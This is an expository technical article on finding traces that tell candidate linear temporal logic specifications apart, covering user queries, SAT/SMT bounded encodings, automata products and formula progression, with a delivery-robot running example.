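# Generating traces that tell candidate temporal logic specifications apart

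## Choosing between temporal formulas by asking about one behaviour

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how events may unfold over time. For example, a formula can require that a drone never enters closed airspace, or that a robot delivers every object it picks up. Amir Pnueli proposed the best-known of these languages, linear temporal logic (LTL), in 1977 for verifying computer programs. Engineers have since used it to write requirements for aircraft software, monitor running systems and set tasks for robots. It can also define a reward that a learning agent receives only when its behaviour satisfies the formula.

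A formula has exactly one meaning, and a computer can check any recorded behaviour against it, but finding the right formula is hard. The owner of a delivery robot, for example, usually knows what the robot should do but cannot write it in logic. The owner can demonstrate the task or describe it in a sentence, but several formulas with different meanings will often fit equally well. One way to choose among them is to find a behaviour that one formula allows and another forbids, and ask the owner whether it is acceptable. Either answer rules out at least one formula, and the owner never has to read any of them.

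### Traces and operators

Atomic propositions are basic facts that are true or false at any given moment. Two are enough for a simple delivery robot. *pickup* is true when the robot picks up an object, and *deliver* is true when it delivers one. A trace is a sequence of steps, each listing the propositions that are true at that step. In the trace {pickup};{deliver}, the robot picks something up at the first step and delivers at the second. In the one-step trace {pickup, deliver}, it does both at once.

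Formulas combine propositions with the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and with four temporal operators. Each formula holds or fails at a particular step of a trace:

- X φ ("next") holds if there is a next step and φ holds there.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step from now up to, but not including, that one.

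A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first step. Only X and U are necessary, since F φ is short for "true U φ" and G φ for ¬F¬φ. U and F differ slightly from "until" and "eventually" in everyday English. φ U ψ holds only if ψ happens, whereas "wait here until I call" allows for the call never coming. F includes the present moment, so a delivery happening now satisfies "eventually deliver".

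These definitions are for LTL on finite traces, which De Giacomo and Vardi call LTLf in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. LTL was originally defined on infinite traces, which suit systems with no natural end, such as an operating system. LTLf has the same syntax, but a formula's meaning can change considerably. On an infinite trace, G F deliver requires deliveries to go on forever. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it requires only a delivery at the last step, because no later step remains to satisfy the "eventually". Every formula of the form X φ, even X true, fails at the last step of a finite trace. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that makes a proposition hold at every other step of an infinite trace. No finite trace satisfies this formula, because the proposition must hold again two steps after each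 occurrence.

A computer cannot store an arbitrary infinite trace, so tools work with traces that consist of a finite prefix followed by a finite cycle that repeats forever. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) represents each such trace as a pair of finite sequences. For example, the trace {pickup};({pickup};{deliver})^ω starts with one pickup and then alternates between pickup and delivery forever. If two LTL formulas disagree on some infinite trace, they also disagree on one of this form, so these traces are enough to tell the formulas apart.

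### Two formulas for a delivery robot

Rival formulas can look much alike. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe a mobile service robot whose user has a definite rule in mind. Two formulas from their example, read over finite traces, are:

- A = G(pickup → F deliver)
- B = G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver))

Under A, whenever the robot picks something up, a delivery must happen at that step or later. Under B, the rule the user wants, the delivery must happen at a later step, with no other pickup in between. A therefore lets the robot collect five objects and make one delivery at the end, while B makes it deal with one object at a time.

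The trace {pickup};{pickup};{deliver} satisfies A because the delivery at the third step follows both pickups. It violates B because the first pickup requires ¬pickup U deliver to hold from the second step onwards, and that step contains a pickup but no delivery.

| Trace | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| {pickup};{deliver} | accepts | accepts |
| {pickup} | rejects | rejects |
| {pickup};{pickup};{deliver} | accepts | rejects |
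| {pickup, deliver} | accepts | rejects |

The first two traces cannot help the user choose between A and B, however clearly the user judges them. The last trace separates the formulas for a different reason from the third, because F allows a simultaneous delivery, while the X in B requires a later one. B is stricter than A, so no trace satisfies B but violates A.

### Where the candidates come from

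Some candidates come from examples. Neider and Gavran use a solver to find a smallest formula that fits a set of accepted and rejected traces, and they note that several smallest formulas with different meanings may fit the same data. In the delivery robot example, if a user accepts {pickup};{deliver} and rejects {pickup}, then A, B and even F deliver alone all fit. With a single demonstration and no rejected trace, a formula that accepts everything fits too. Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, avoid this by assuming that nobody demonstrates more than the task requires, so every shorter prefix of the demonstration counts as a failure. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, allow for sensor errors in the recordings by accepting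 a formula that fits some trace close to each recorded one. This condition is weaker, so more formulas remain as candidates. Roy and Huang enumerate every formula up to a chosen size that agrees with the labels so far, which in their experiments meant as many as 5.1 million candidates.

Other candidates come from English sentences. Language models now translate English into temporal logic readily, but Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* that the models were better at producing well-formed formulas than at capturing the meaning. Sometimes the sentence itself is ambiguous. Saha and colleagues discuss the instruction "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 are places. A strict reading forbids the robot from being at AP2 before it has reached AP1, while a loose reading allows it. A robot that goes to AP2, then to AP1,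 then back to AP2 to stay satisfies only the loose reading.

How often translations diverge depends heavily on the text. Saha and colleagues gave the same inputs to four generators based on language models. The four produced formulas with the same behaviour for 86.7% of inputs on a benchmark of short requirements, averaging nine words, but for only 25% on sections of the Virginia driving code, averaging 273 words. Some of this disagreement is surely error by the generators rather than ambiguity in the law. The distinction hardly matters to the person who must pick a formula, because there are several candidates either way.

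### Distinguishing traces

A distinguishing trace for two formulas A and B is a trace that satisfies one and violates the other. Equivalently, it satisfies

(A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B).

Gavran and colleagues search for traces that satisfy this formula. Writing the condition this way makes finding a good question a standard problem that several kinds of program can tackle. A SAT solver takes a Boolean formula, built from true/false variables, and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Modern SAT solvers can handle millions of variables. Once the trace length is fixed, a SAT solver can search for a distinguishing trace, using one variable for each proposition at each step. An SMT solver also handles constraints that involve numbers and other data, such as a robot's coordinates or the count of items on a tile. A model checker takes a description of a system and a temporal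 formula, checks whether every behaviour of the system satisfies the formula, and returns a counterexample if one does not. If it is asked to verify that A and B always agree, it will return a distinguishing trace whenever the system can produce one.

Sometimes two formulas look different but mean the same thing, so no trace distinguishes them. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) gives "a holds until b holds or always a holds" as an example of ambiguity that needs a human to resolve. The sentence can be grouped as (a U b) ∨ G a or as a U (b ∨ G a). Both formulas accept exactly the same traces, because if *a* holds up to some step and at every step from then on, it holds throughout. A search for a distinguishing trace would find none, so the user would not need to choose between them.

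### The loop of questions

A full session repeats one short cycle:

1. Gather a set of candidate formulas.
2. Pick two of them and search for a distinguishing trace.
3. If there is none, the two are equivalent, so drop one and pick another pair.
4. Otherwise show the trace to the user and ask whether it is acceptable. Learning theorists call this a membership query.
5. Delete every candidate that disagrees with the answer. The survivors form what is called the version space.
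6. Return to step 2, and stop when no two survivors can be told apart.

Each answer eliminates one of the two formulas being compared, because the trace satisfies exactly one of them. It often eliminates many other candidates.

Roy and Huang's robot example illustrates the cycle. Their user, simulated by a program that knows B, starts by accepting {pickup};{deliver} and rejecting {pickup, deliver}. The rejection eliminates A but not G(pickup → F X deliver), which requires a strictly later delivery but permits extra pickups before it. When the learner later compares that formula with B, it produces the trace {pickup};{pickup};{deliver}. The user rejects it, and B becomes the leading hypothesis. The run ends with B after 16 labelled traces, including the first two.

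LTLTalk, a tool by Gavran and colleagues, works on a much smaller set and shows its traces as animations of a robot in a world of coloured tiles. A user asks the robot to "take one red item" from a certain tile and demonstrates the task once. Four candidates remain: take one red item, take one item of any colour, take every red item, or cross a wet tile before taking every red item. The tool first shows the robot picking up a green triangle from that tile. The user rejects this, which rules out taking an item of any colour. Next, the tool shows the robot reaching the tile without crossing a wet one and taking one of the two red items there. The user accepts, which rules out the two candidates that require taking every red item.

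The loop can only return a formula from the initial candidate set. Suppose the robot's owner wants a later delivery but does not mind extra pickups, and the only candidates are A and B. The owner rejects {pickup, deliver}, which eliminates A, so the loop returns B even though B is also wrong. Roy and Huang raise this objection against LTLTalk, whose short list may leave out the intended formula, and it is the main reason their own learner keeps every consistent formula up to a size limit. That limit must still be large enough to include the intended formula. A single mistaken verdict from the user also removes the right formula permanently.

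### Why the user sees a trace

Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, argue that inspecting a formula can be as hard as writing one, which is a reason to show users traces instead of the candidate formulas. To approve a formula, the reader has to be confident that the set of behaviours it describes contains everything acceptable and nothing else, whereas judging a trace only requires deciding whether one behaviour is acceptable. Researchers as well as learners have trouble with LTL. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) studied misconceptions in both groups in *Little Tricky Logic*, and Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) extended the catalogue of errors to finite traces in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*.

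Letting users supply the traces themselves is also not enough. People can show a robot how to do a task, but Gavran and colleagues observe that users get confused when asked to demonstrate how *not* to do it, and examples of good behaviour alone cannot, in general, determine a formula. Classical learning algorithms require something even harder, since the user must say whether a hypothesis is exactly right and give a counterexample if it is not. Someone who could do that reliably would need little help with the logic. In the loop above, the person only has to judge traces that the machine constructs.

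Mendoza and colleagues concede, however, that a trace with many variables can be difficult to assess when the requirement behind it is complex. The three-step robot trace has two propositions and takes a few seconds to read, but a trace from an autopilot requirement may list a dozen signals at every step, most of them irrelevant to how the candidates differ.

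## Finding a distinguishing trace with SAT and SMT solvers

SAT formulas have no temporal operators, so a program that uses a SAT solver to find a distinguishing trace must first fix the length of the trace. It then encodes the condition that the trace satisfies specification A and violates specification B, using separate variables for each step.

Engineers call this technique bounded model checking. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, by Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, introduced it in 1999 for finding faults in hardware. Model checkers then usually stored sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), a graph form of Boolean functions that can outgrow a computer's memory. The new method built one Boolean formula, satisfiable exactly when the system had a counterexample of a given length, and passed it to a SAT solver. One test used a faulty 15-cell circuit that was supposed to share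 a resource among 15 users. The better of two BDD-based checkers took 1,429 seconds to find a counterexample, while both SAT solvers took a second or less. Biere and colleagues deliberately picked circuits that BDDs handle badly, so the gap overstates the method's general advantage. Still, finding a distinguishing trace is very close to the task the method did so well, which was finding a single behaviour that breaks a rule.

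Searching for a distinguishing trace is simpler because there is no system to describe unless somebody adds an environment model, so any sequence of steps is allowed. The condition (A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B) replaces the violated property.

Fixing the trace length also lowers the problem's complexity. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026) recall in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* that deciding whether any finite trace satisfies an LTLf formula is PSPACE-complete. For traces of bounded length, the problem is NP-complete. SAT is also NP-complete, so the bounded problem can be translated into a SAT formula of reasonable size. Without a bound, the shortest trace that satisfies an LTLf formula can be exponentially longer than the formula.

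### Variables, rules and clauses

The encoding covers traces of exactly k steps, numbered from 0 to k − 1. At each step, it has one variable for each proposition and one auxiliary variable for each larger subformula. The variable φ@i represents "φ holds at step i". The formula A = G(pickup → F deliver) needs five variables per step: pickup@i, deliver@i, (F deliver)@i, (pickup → F deliver)@i and A@i.

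The solver can choose the propositions freely, but constraints tie each auxiliary variable to the variables for its parts. For "not", "and" and "or", all of these belong to the same step. For example, (φ ∧ ψ)@i is true exactly when φ@i and ψ@i both are. The temporal operators also look one step ahead:

| Formula | Value at step i, if another step follows | Value at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ@(i+1) | false |
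| F φ | φ@i or (F φ)@(i+1) | φ@i |
| G φ | φ@i and (G φ)@(i+1) | φ@i |
| φ U ψ | ψ@i, or both φ@i and (φ U ψ)@(i+1) | ψ@i |

The middle column unrolls each operator by one step. "Eventually deliver" holds now if the robot delivers now or if "eventually deliver" holds at the next step. The right-hand column stops the recursion and follows from a lemma about one-step traces that Li, Zhang and colleagues prove in *LTLf Satisfiability Checking*.

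Most SAT solvers take their input as clauses, each of which joins variables or negated variables with "or". If u stands for (φ U ψ)@i and u′ for (φ U ψ)@(i+1), four clauses express the rule for U:

- ¬u ∨ ψ@i ∨ φ@i
- ¬u ∨ ψ@i ∨ u′
- u ∨ ¬ψ@i
- u ∨ ¬φ@i ∨ ¬u′

The first two prevent u from being true when the "until" fails, and the last two prevent it from being false when the "until" holds. Finding a distinguishing trace requires both directions, because the trace has to make one formula true and the other false.

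A and B, where B = G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), have ten distinct subformulas between them, so a trace of k steps needs about 10k variables. Early encodings grew much faster. The 1999 translation expanded φ U ψ at each step into a list of all the positions where ψ might occur. Biere, Heljanko and colleagues calculate in *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* (2006) that its size could grow with the cube of k, and that sharing repeated parts cannot bring the growth below quadratic for a formula such as G(r → (p U q)), which has nearly the same shape as B. Their own encoding uses recursive rules like those in the table and grows in proportion to k.

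The same grid of variables can also be used to find an unknown formula from known traces, which is how Gavran and colleagues generate candidate formulas for LTLTalk. Their solver has a variable for each node of the formula at each time step, and further variables that determine the operator at each node. To find a distinguishing trace, they keep the two formulas fixed and solve for the trace.

### The delivery robot at length 1

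With k = 1, step 0 is also the last step, so only the right-hand column of the table applies. In A, the G disappears and F deliver becomes deliver, which leaves

pickup@0 → deliver@0.

In B, the G also disappears, but the part starting with X is false because there is no next step. This leaves pickup@0 → false, which is equivalent to ¬pickup@0.

"A and not B" therefore reduces to

(pickup@0 → deliver@0) ∧ pickup@0.

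The second part makes *pickup* true, and the first part then makes *deliver* true. The solver returns the only solution, the one-step trace {pickup, deliver}.

"B and not A" reduces to ¬pickup@0 ∧ pickup@0 ∧ ¬deliver@0, which is a contradiction. Longer traces cannot satisfy it either, because B implies A. If a trace satisfies B and has a pickup at step i, then ¬pickup U deliver holds at step i + 1, so a delivery happens at that step or later. F deliver therefore holds at step i. This is true of every pickup, so the trace satisfies A.

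A and B differ in two ways, but short traces show only one of them. Five of the 16 possible two-step traces satisfy A and violate B, and all five contain a step with both a pickup and a delivery. The other difference, the extra pickup before a delivery, appears by itself only in traces of at least three steps. If a constraint rules out picking up and delivering in the same step, the solver finds no trace at lengths 1 and 2 and exactly one at length 3, {pickup};{pickup};{deliver}.

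### Raising the bound

Tools normally try k = 1, then k = 2, and so on until the solver finds a trace, so the first trace found is as short as possible. Biere and colleagues counted this among the main advantages of their method in 1999, because a short counterexample is easier to understand.

A failure at one bound only shows that no distinguishing trace of that length exists. For example, F deliver agrees with deliver ∨ X deliver ∨ X X deliver, which requires a delivery within the first three steps, on every trace of up to three steps. At length 4, the trace {};{};{};{deliver} satisfies only the first formula. A tool that stopped after k = 3 would wrongly treat the two as equivalent.

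On infinite traces, a tool can skip bounds to save time because a solution at one bound guarantees a solution at every larger one, as Biere and colleagues proved in 2006. This guarantee does not hold for finite traces of exactly k steps. For example, the formulas *deliver* and *deliver* ∧ X true differ only on traces of length 1, since every longer trace satisfies X true. A search that started at k = 2 would never tell them apart.

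Consecutive bounds produce nearly identical problems, so starting afresh each time is wasteful. As a SAT solver searches, it derives clauses that rule out combinations of values that cannot be part of a solution. Keeping these clauses speeds up the next search, but some depend on where the trace ended. At k = 1, (F deliver)@0 equals deliver@0. At k = 2, it can also be true because of a delivery at step 1, so any clause the solver derived from the earlier equality may now be wrong.

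The 2006 paper separates the constraints that hold for every k from the few that depend on the current end of the trace. In the delivery example, the permanent rule would be "(F deliver)@0 is true exactly when deliver@0 or (F deliver)@1 is true", and "(F deliver)@1 is false" would be a temporary addition while k = 1. When k increases, the solver discards the temporary constraints and whatever it learned from them, and keeps the rest. Biere and colleagues found that this substantially sped up their already compact encoding.

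### Loops for infinite traces

For infinite traces, the solver looks for a trace that ends in a repeating cycle. The encoding again has k steps, with a loop variable for each one. If the loop variable for step j is true, the trace returns to step j after the last step. At most one of these variables may be true. The value of X φ at the last step is then the value of φ at the start of the loop.

The first example in the 1999 paper shows why the loop is necessary. A three-bit register shifts its contents by one place at each step. It should take in a 0 each time, so that it eventually contains only zeros, but by mistake it takes in a 1. A counterexample is a run in which the register is never all zeros. Three non-zero states in a row are not enough to show this, because the fourth might be all zeros. Biere and colleagues therefore require a transition from the third state back to one of the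 three. The solver can meet this condition with a register that contains three 1s at every step.

F and U need more care because their rules become circular on a loop. If the loop is a single step, the rule for F makes (F deliver)@0 true exactly when deliver@0 or (F deliver)@0 is true. The solver can satisfy this by making (F deliver)@0 true and deliver@0 false. With this faulty encoding, a tool could present ({pickup})^ω, in which the robot picks things up forever and never delivers, as a trace that satisfies A and violates B, when it actually violates both. If the user wanted A, they would correctly reject the trace, and the tool would wrongly delete A.

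To prevent this, Biere and colleagues require that if φ U ψ holds at the last step of a looping trace, ψ must hold at some step inside the loop. This constraint also covers F, which is a special case of U. G does not have this problem, because if G φ is true all the way round a loop, φ must be true at every step of it. Before applying these rules, the encoding moves all negations inwards until they stand directly in front of propositions. This matters for distinguishing traces, which always involve a negated formula. For example, the ¬G at the front of ¬B becomes F ¬, so the constraint applies to it.

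The shortest distinguishing trace can change when traces are infinite. If the robot picks up and delivers at every step forever, both A and B hold, because the robot always delivers again at the next step. No trace that repeats a single step from the start separates A from B. The shortest trace that does is {pickup, deliver};({})^ω, in which the robot picks up and delivers once and then stays idle.

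Infinite-trace encodings also allow a trace without a loop, but they treat it as a prefix of a longer trace. They always make G φ false on such a trace, because φ might fail later. In LTLf the trace ends after k steps, so G φ is true if φ holds at all of them. Using an infinite-trace encoding for finite traces would therefore make G φ false even on traces that satisfy it.

### When a failed search proves equivalence

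A solver that searches for a trace satisfying "B and not A" will find none at k = 1, 2, 3 or any later bound. To conclude that no such trace exists, a tool needs either a separate argument, like the one above, or a completeness threshold, which is a length L such that if any trace satisfies the formula, some trace of at most L steps does.

For finite traces, the way Li and colleagues check formulas gives a threshold. After each step, they track what the rest of the trace must satisfy, and they call each possible set of remaining requirements a state. A formula with n subformulas has at most 2^n states. If a trace passes through the same state twice, removing the steps in between leaves a shorter trace that still satisfies the formula. A shortest satisfying trace therefore never repeats a state and has at most about 2^n steps. "B and not A" has about a dozen subformulas, so its threshold is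 roughly 4,000 steps, which is a long search for a result that can be proved by hand in a few lines.

The 1999 paper gives a threshold of m × 2^n for infinite traces of a system with m states, where n is the size of the formula. Biere and colleagues also explain that a polynomial threshold is unlikely to exist in general, because it would imply that PSPACE equals NP, which few complexity theorists believe.

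A tool can often stop sooner by checking whether longer traces could still yield a solution. The 2006 paper describes such a check. At each bound, the solver first looks for a partial trace that never repeats a state and might still extend to a solution. If none exists, longer traces cannot succeed either, and the search ends with a proof that there is no solution. This can still take a long time for systems such as a binary counter, which passes through exponentially many states before it repeats one. In the experiments, the check slowed the search down, and methods based on BDDs remained better at proving properties. Bounded search is therefore good at finding a distinguishing trace but much weaker at showing that two formulas are equivalent, which automata can decide exactly.

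Many practical tools set a maximum trace length, so they sometimes treat two formulas as equivalent when they differ only on longer traces. That may be harmless for a robot whose tasks take five steps, but it is more serious for a requirement about what happens after the hundredth delivery.

### Counts, positions and clocks

Some requirements involve quantities, such as a robot having to carry at most three objects, stay two metres from people or deliver within 30 seconds. With an SMT solver, the variables at each step can be integers or real numbers, and comparisons such as load ≤ 3 replace propositions. The rules for X, F, G and U stay the same. *Another Look at LTL Modulo Theory over Finite and Infinite Traces* (Bombardelli, Cimatti and colleagues) notes that, for basic safety properties, bounded model checking still works if one simply replaces the SAT solver with an SMT solver. Suppose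 the candidates are G(load ≤ 4) and G(load ≤ 3). A trace of length 1 satisfies the first but not the second if load ≤ 4 and load > 3, so the solver returns a trace in which the robot carries four objects.

Comparisons can also link one step to the next. If v′ is the value of v at the next step, G(v′ > v) requires v to keep increasing. On a finite trace, v′ has no natural value at the last step. Bombardelli and colleagues assign it a default value, acknowledge that the choice is arbitrary, and recommend writing "if there is a next step, then v′ > v" instead. Without this condition, two candidates might differ only because of the default value, and the solver could produce a trace that separates them for a reason no user would recognise.

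If a whole number increases forever along an infinite trace, it never returns to an earlier value, so no repeating cycle can represent the trace. A bounded search for a loop would therefore fail at every k even though the formula is satisfiable. Finite traces avoid this problem, but when numbers are unbounded, the count of states no longer provides a completeness threshold.

A tool can compile integers with small limits into true/false variables, so they do not require an SMT solver. Gavran and colleagues describe LTLTalk's world with such integers, including the robot's coordinates, the number of red circles on a tile and the number of objects the robot is carrying. One constraint makes a move change the robot's coordinates by the right amount and prevents the robot from entering a wall. LTLTalk still uses an SMT solver, Z3, mainly because Z3 can minimise quantities such as the length of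 the trace. This compilation does not work for real-valued clocks or unbounded counters.

### Alloy

Danas, Nelson and colleagues use a SAT solver in *Formal Dialogue Model for Language Grounding Error Recovery* without writing Boolean constraints themselves. They describe the robot and its surroundings in Alloy, a modelling language based on sets and relations. A robot's run could be a relation that pairs each step with a room. Alloy's compiler, Kodkod, takes an upper limit on the size of each set and creates a Boolean variable for every pair the relation might contain. Five steps and four rooms would give 20 variables. "At some later step" becomes an "or" over the steps, and "at every later step" becomes an "and", which is enough to express F and G. The limit on the number of steps plays the same role as k. Kodkod also attaches a variable to each translated subformula, much like the auxiliary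 variables φ@i.

One of their examples is the command "avoid room 1 until you go to landmark 1". The correct formula is (¬room_1) U landmark_1, and a plausible mistranslation is (¬landmark_1) U room_1. Alloy finds a run that satisfies both and another that satisfies only the mistranslation, but none that satisfies only the correct formula. Landmark 1 is inside room 1, so a robot that stays out of the room until it reaches the landmark cannot have visited the landmark before entering the room. On this map, the correct formula therefore implies the mistranslation, just as B implies A. If the landmark were outside the room, a robot that went to the landmark and never entered the room would satisfy only the correct formula. Alloy checks only runs within the size limit, but the reasoning from the map applies to runs of any length.

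Comparing ten candidate formulas took 3 to 20 seconds on an 8-by-8 grid, but only 1 to 2 seconds with a less detailed model that left out the grid positions. Danas and colleagues expected a tenfold improvement from reusing the solver's work between comparisons, which share most of their constraints, but they had not yet tried it.

### Solvers built for temporal logic

A program that searches for a satisfying trace does not have to increase k itself. In 2013, De Giacomo and Vardi showed how to translate an LTLf formula into an LTL formula that existing tools could handle. The translation adds a proposition that is true during the finite trace and false forever afterwards. However, the tool then spends time looking for a loop, which a finite trace does not need.

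In 2014, Li and colleagues presented what they believed was the first solver built for LTLf. It explores the states described above one by one and stops when it reaches a state in which the trace may end. If it runs out of states, it has proved that no trace satisfies the formula.

Four years later, *SAT-based Explicit Satisfiability Checking* (2018) introduced CDLSC, an algorithm that uses a SAT solver to generate the states. When a state cannot lead to an acceptable end within a certain number of steps, the SAT solver identifies a small part of the state that causes this, and the algorithm can then exclude every other state containing that part. CDLSC makes several SAT calls for each length, while bounded model checking makes only one, but CDLSC can also prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. On average, it was about four times as fast as the next-best method in the comparison, which used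 general-purpose model checking.

Some solvers are also designed for infinite traces. *LTLGuard* (2026), a system that uses compact language models to write LTL, checks its formulas with BLACK, a solver from 2021. If a formula is satisfiable, the checker returns an infinite trace that satisfies it. If not, it returns an unsatisfiable core, a part of the formula that is contradictory on its own. When the formula is "B and not A", a core could help explain why no trace satisfies B but violates A.

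Bounded search is usually enough for two formulas that probably differ, and starting from k = 1 guarantees a shortest trace. The dedicated solvers are more useful when the candidates may be equivalent and the tool must prove they are before dropping one.

### What a solution guarantees

Any solution translates into a trace by listing the propositions that are true at each step. If the encoding is correct, this trace satisfies one formula and violates the other. A program can check this without relying on the solver by evaluating both formulas on the trace, working backwards from the last step with the rules in the table. For infinite traces, a similar check would catch the case where the robot's delivery is always postponed.

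A trace can satisfy the constraints and still be hard for a person to judge, even one as short as {pickup, deliver}. Fionda and colleagues define an explanation of a verdict as a minimal set of trace entries that guarantees the verdict, whatever the other entries are. Under this definition, the explanation for {pickup, deliver} differs between the two formulas. A accepts the trace because of the delivery, and would accept it without the pickup. B rejects it because no later step remains in which to deliver after the pickup, and would reject it even without the simultaneous delivery. One user might reasonably think the question is whether the robot may pick up and deliver at the same moment. Another might think the recording stopped too early, and a third might object that the robot cannot do both at once.

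## Exact search with automata and formula progression

Bounded search works poorly on equivalent formulas, because failing to find a distinguishing trace at one length doesn't rule out a longer one. Given enough time and memory, two other methods either return a distinguishing trace or prove that none exists. One turns the formulas into automata, and the other rewrites them one trace step at a time.

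### Running two automata side by side

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states. It begins in a fixed start state, moves to exactly one next state for each step of a trace, and accepts the trace if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. Every LTLf formula has a DFA that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it.

Roy and Huang use the formulas *a* U *b* and F *b* as an example. The DFA for F *b* needs two states. It stays in "waiting" until a step contains *b*, then moves to "done" and accepts whatever follows. The DFA for *a* U *b* also has a "failed" state. It moves there from "waiting" if a step contains neither *a* nor *b*, and it can never leave.

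To compare the formulas, a program combines their automata into a product automaton, which runs both on the same trace. Each product state is a pair of states, one from each automaton, and is accepting if exactly one of the two is accepting. The product, usually called the symmetric-difference automaton, therefore accepts exactly the traces on which the formulas disagree. The program then looks for a path from the start to an accepting pair. The steps of any such path form a distinguishing trace, and if no path exists, the formulas are equivalent.

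In the example, the product has six pairs, of which four are reachable. An empty step, in which neither proposition is true, takes the product from (waiting, waiting) to (failed, waiting). A step with *b* then takes it to (failed, done), the only reachable accepting pair. The resulting trace, {};{b}, satisfies F b and violates a U b.

Building the automata is the most computationally demanding step. *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2017) describes a common method, which translates the formula into first-order logic and then uses the program MONA to generate the DFA. The number of states can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) proves that this growth is unavoidable for a closely related type of automaton, which applies an LTLf formula to the prefixes of infinite traces. Better engineering still helps on ordinary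 formulas. In *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool*, Duret-Lutz and Zhu (2026) translate LTLf directly into a DFA stored as decision diagrams that share their nodes. They use the DFA to construct controllers, and their tool outperformed existing ones on their benchmarks.

### Rewriting the formula after each step

After reading each step of a trace, formula progression replaces the formula with whatever the rest of the trace must satisfy. This avoids building a complete automaton for each formula. The rules unroll the temporal operators much as the SAT encoding does, but forwards through a trace, one known step at a time. Below, φ′ is the result of progressing φ through the current step.

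| Formula | What the rest of the trace must satisfy | Value if no steps remain |
|---|---|---|
| p | true if the step contains p, otherwise false | false |
| ¬p | false if the step contains p, otherwise true | true |
| X φ | φ, and at least one more step must follow | false |
| F φ | φ′ ∨ F φ | false |
| G φ | φ′ ∧ G φ | true |
| φ U ψ | ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)) | false |

For "and" and "or", progression rewrites each side separately. The right-hand column gives the end value, which determines whether the trace may stop at this point. X needs the extra condition because G φ has the end value true, so without the condition a one-step trace would satisfy X G φ even though it has no next step.

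To compare two formulas, Roy and Huang progress both through the same steps and search breadth-first over the resulting pairs. For a U b and F b, the search goes as follows:

| Steps read | Rest of a U b | Rest of F b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | a U b | F b | end values agree |
| {} | false | F b | end values agree, so continue |
| {a} | a U b | F b | pair already seen |
| {b} or {a, b} | true | true | identical, so drop |
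| {};{b} | false | true | end values differ |

The one-step trace {} violates both a U b and F b, so it does not distinguish them. After {}, however, a U b can no longer be satisfied while F b still can, so adding a step where b holds produces a distinguishing trace. Of the 16 possible two-step traces, only {};{b} and {};{a, b} distinguish the formulas, and no shorter trace does.

### Keeping the search finite

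Repeated rewriting can produce longer and longer formulas that mean the same thing. *Forward LTLf Synthesis* (2023) gives the example (G a) U (F b). After a step {a}, the rules turn it into

F b ∨ (G a ∧ φ),

where φ is the original formula. After another {a}, the result is

F b ∨ (G a ∧ (F b ∨ (G a ∧ φ))).

The progressed formula keeps growing with every further {a}, although the minimal DFA never leaves its start state. A search that compared formulas only by their structure would keep treating these equivalent formulas as new forever.

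Roy and Huang prevent this by storing each formula as a set of clauses joined by "or", where each clause joins subformulas by "and". Multiplying out the longer formula above gives the clauses F b, G a ∧ F b, and G a ∧ φ. The program deletes the second clause, which is redundant because it contains everything in the first. This leaves the same formula as after the first {a}, so the search can detect the repetition. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) achieves the same by testing whether two formulas are propositionally equivalent, treating their temporal parts as Boolean variables.

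Some equivalent formulas still look different in this form, so the search visits more pairs than necessary, but its answer remains correct. The number of pairs is finite because progression adds no new temporal subformulas, apart from two fixed ones that record whether another step follows. With m subformulas, there are 2^m possible clauses and at most 2^(2^m) sets of clauses. Roy and Huang show that m is at most twice the size of the formula plus two.

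This bound is a poor estimate for ordinary formulas. The delivery robot's formula A = G(pickup → F deliver) has size 5, so m could be 12 and the bound is 2^4096, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Progression from A reaches only two formulas, A itself and "A, with a delivery still owed". The doubly exponential worst case applies to the number of pairs. A shortest distinguishing trace is still at most exponentially long, because the threshold from the previous section holds.

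### The correctness lemma

Roy and Huang prove that, without a limit on the search, both methods always terminate. The methods return a trace if and only if some finite trace satisfies exactly one of the two formulas, and every trace they return does so. If they report that no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent. Roy and Huang also prove that progression returns a shortest distinguishing trace.

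The proof works because a pair of progressed formulas contains everything about the past that can affect the future. If two traces lead to the same pair, any continuation that separates the formulas after one trace also separates them after the other, so the search can keep only the trace it found first. It can also abandon a pair of identical formulas, because no continuation will make them disagree. Breadth-first search examines every remaining trace of k steps before any of k + 1, so the first separating trace it finds is as short as possible. If several are equally short, the fixed order in which the program tries the possible steps determines which one it returns.

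Roy and Huang's learner first tries a pool of all short traces and uses an exact method only if none of them tells the candidates apart. Most comparisons need only the pool. The pool contains every trace up to the greatest length that keeps the total within 5,000, which is four steps for three propositions.

### Proving that there is nothing to ask

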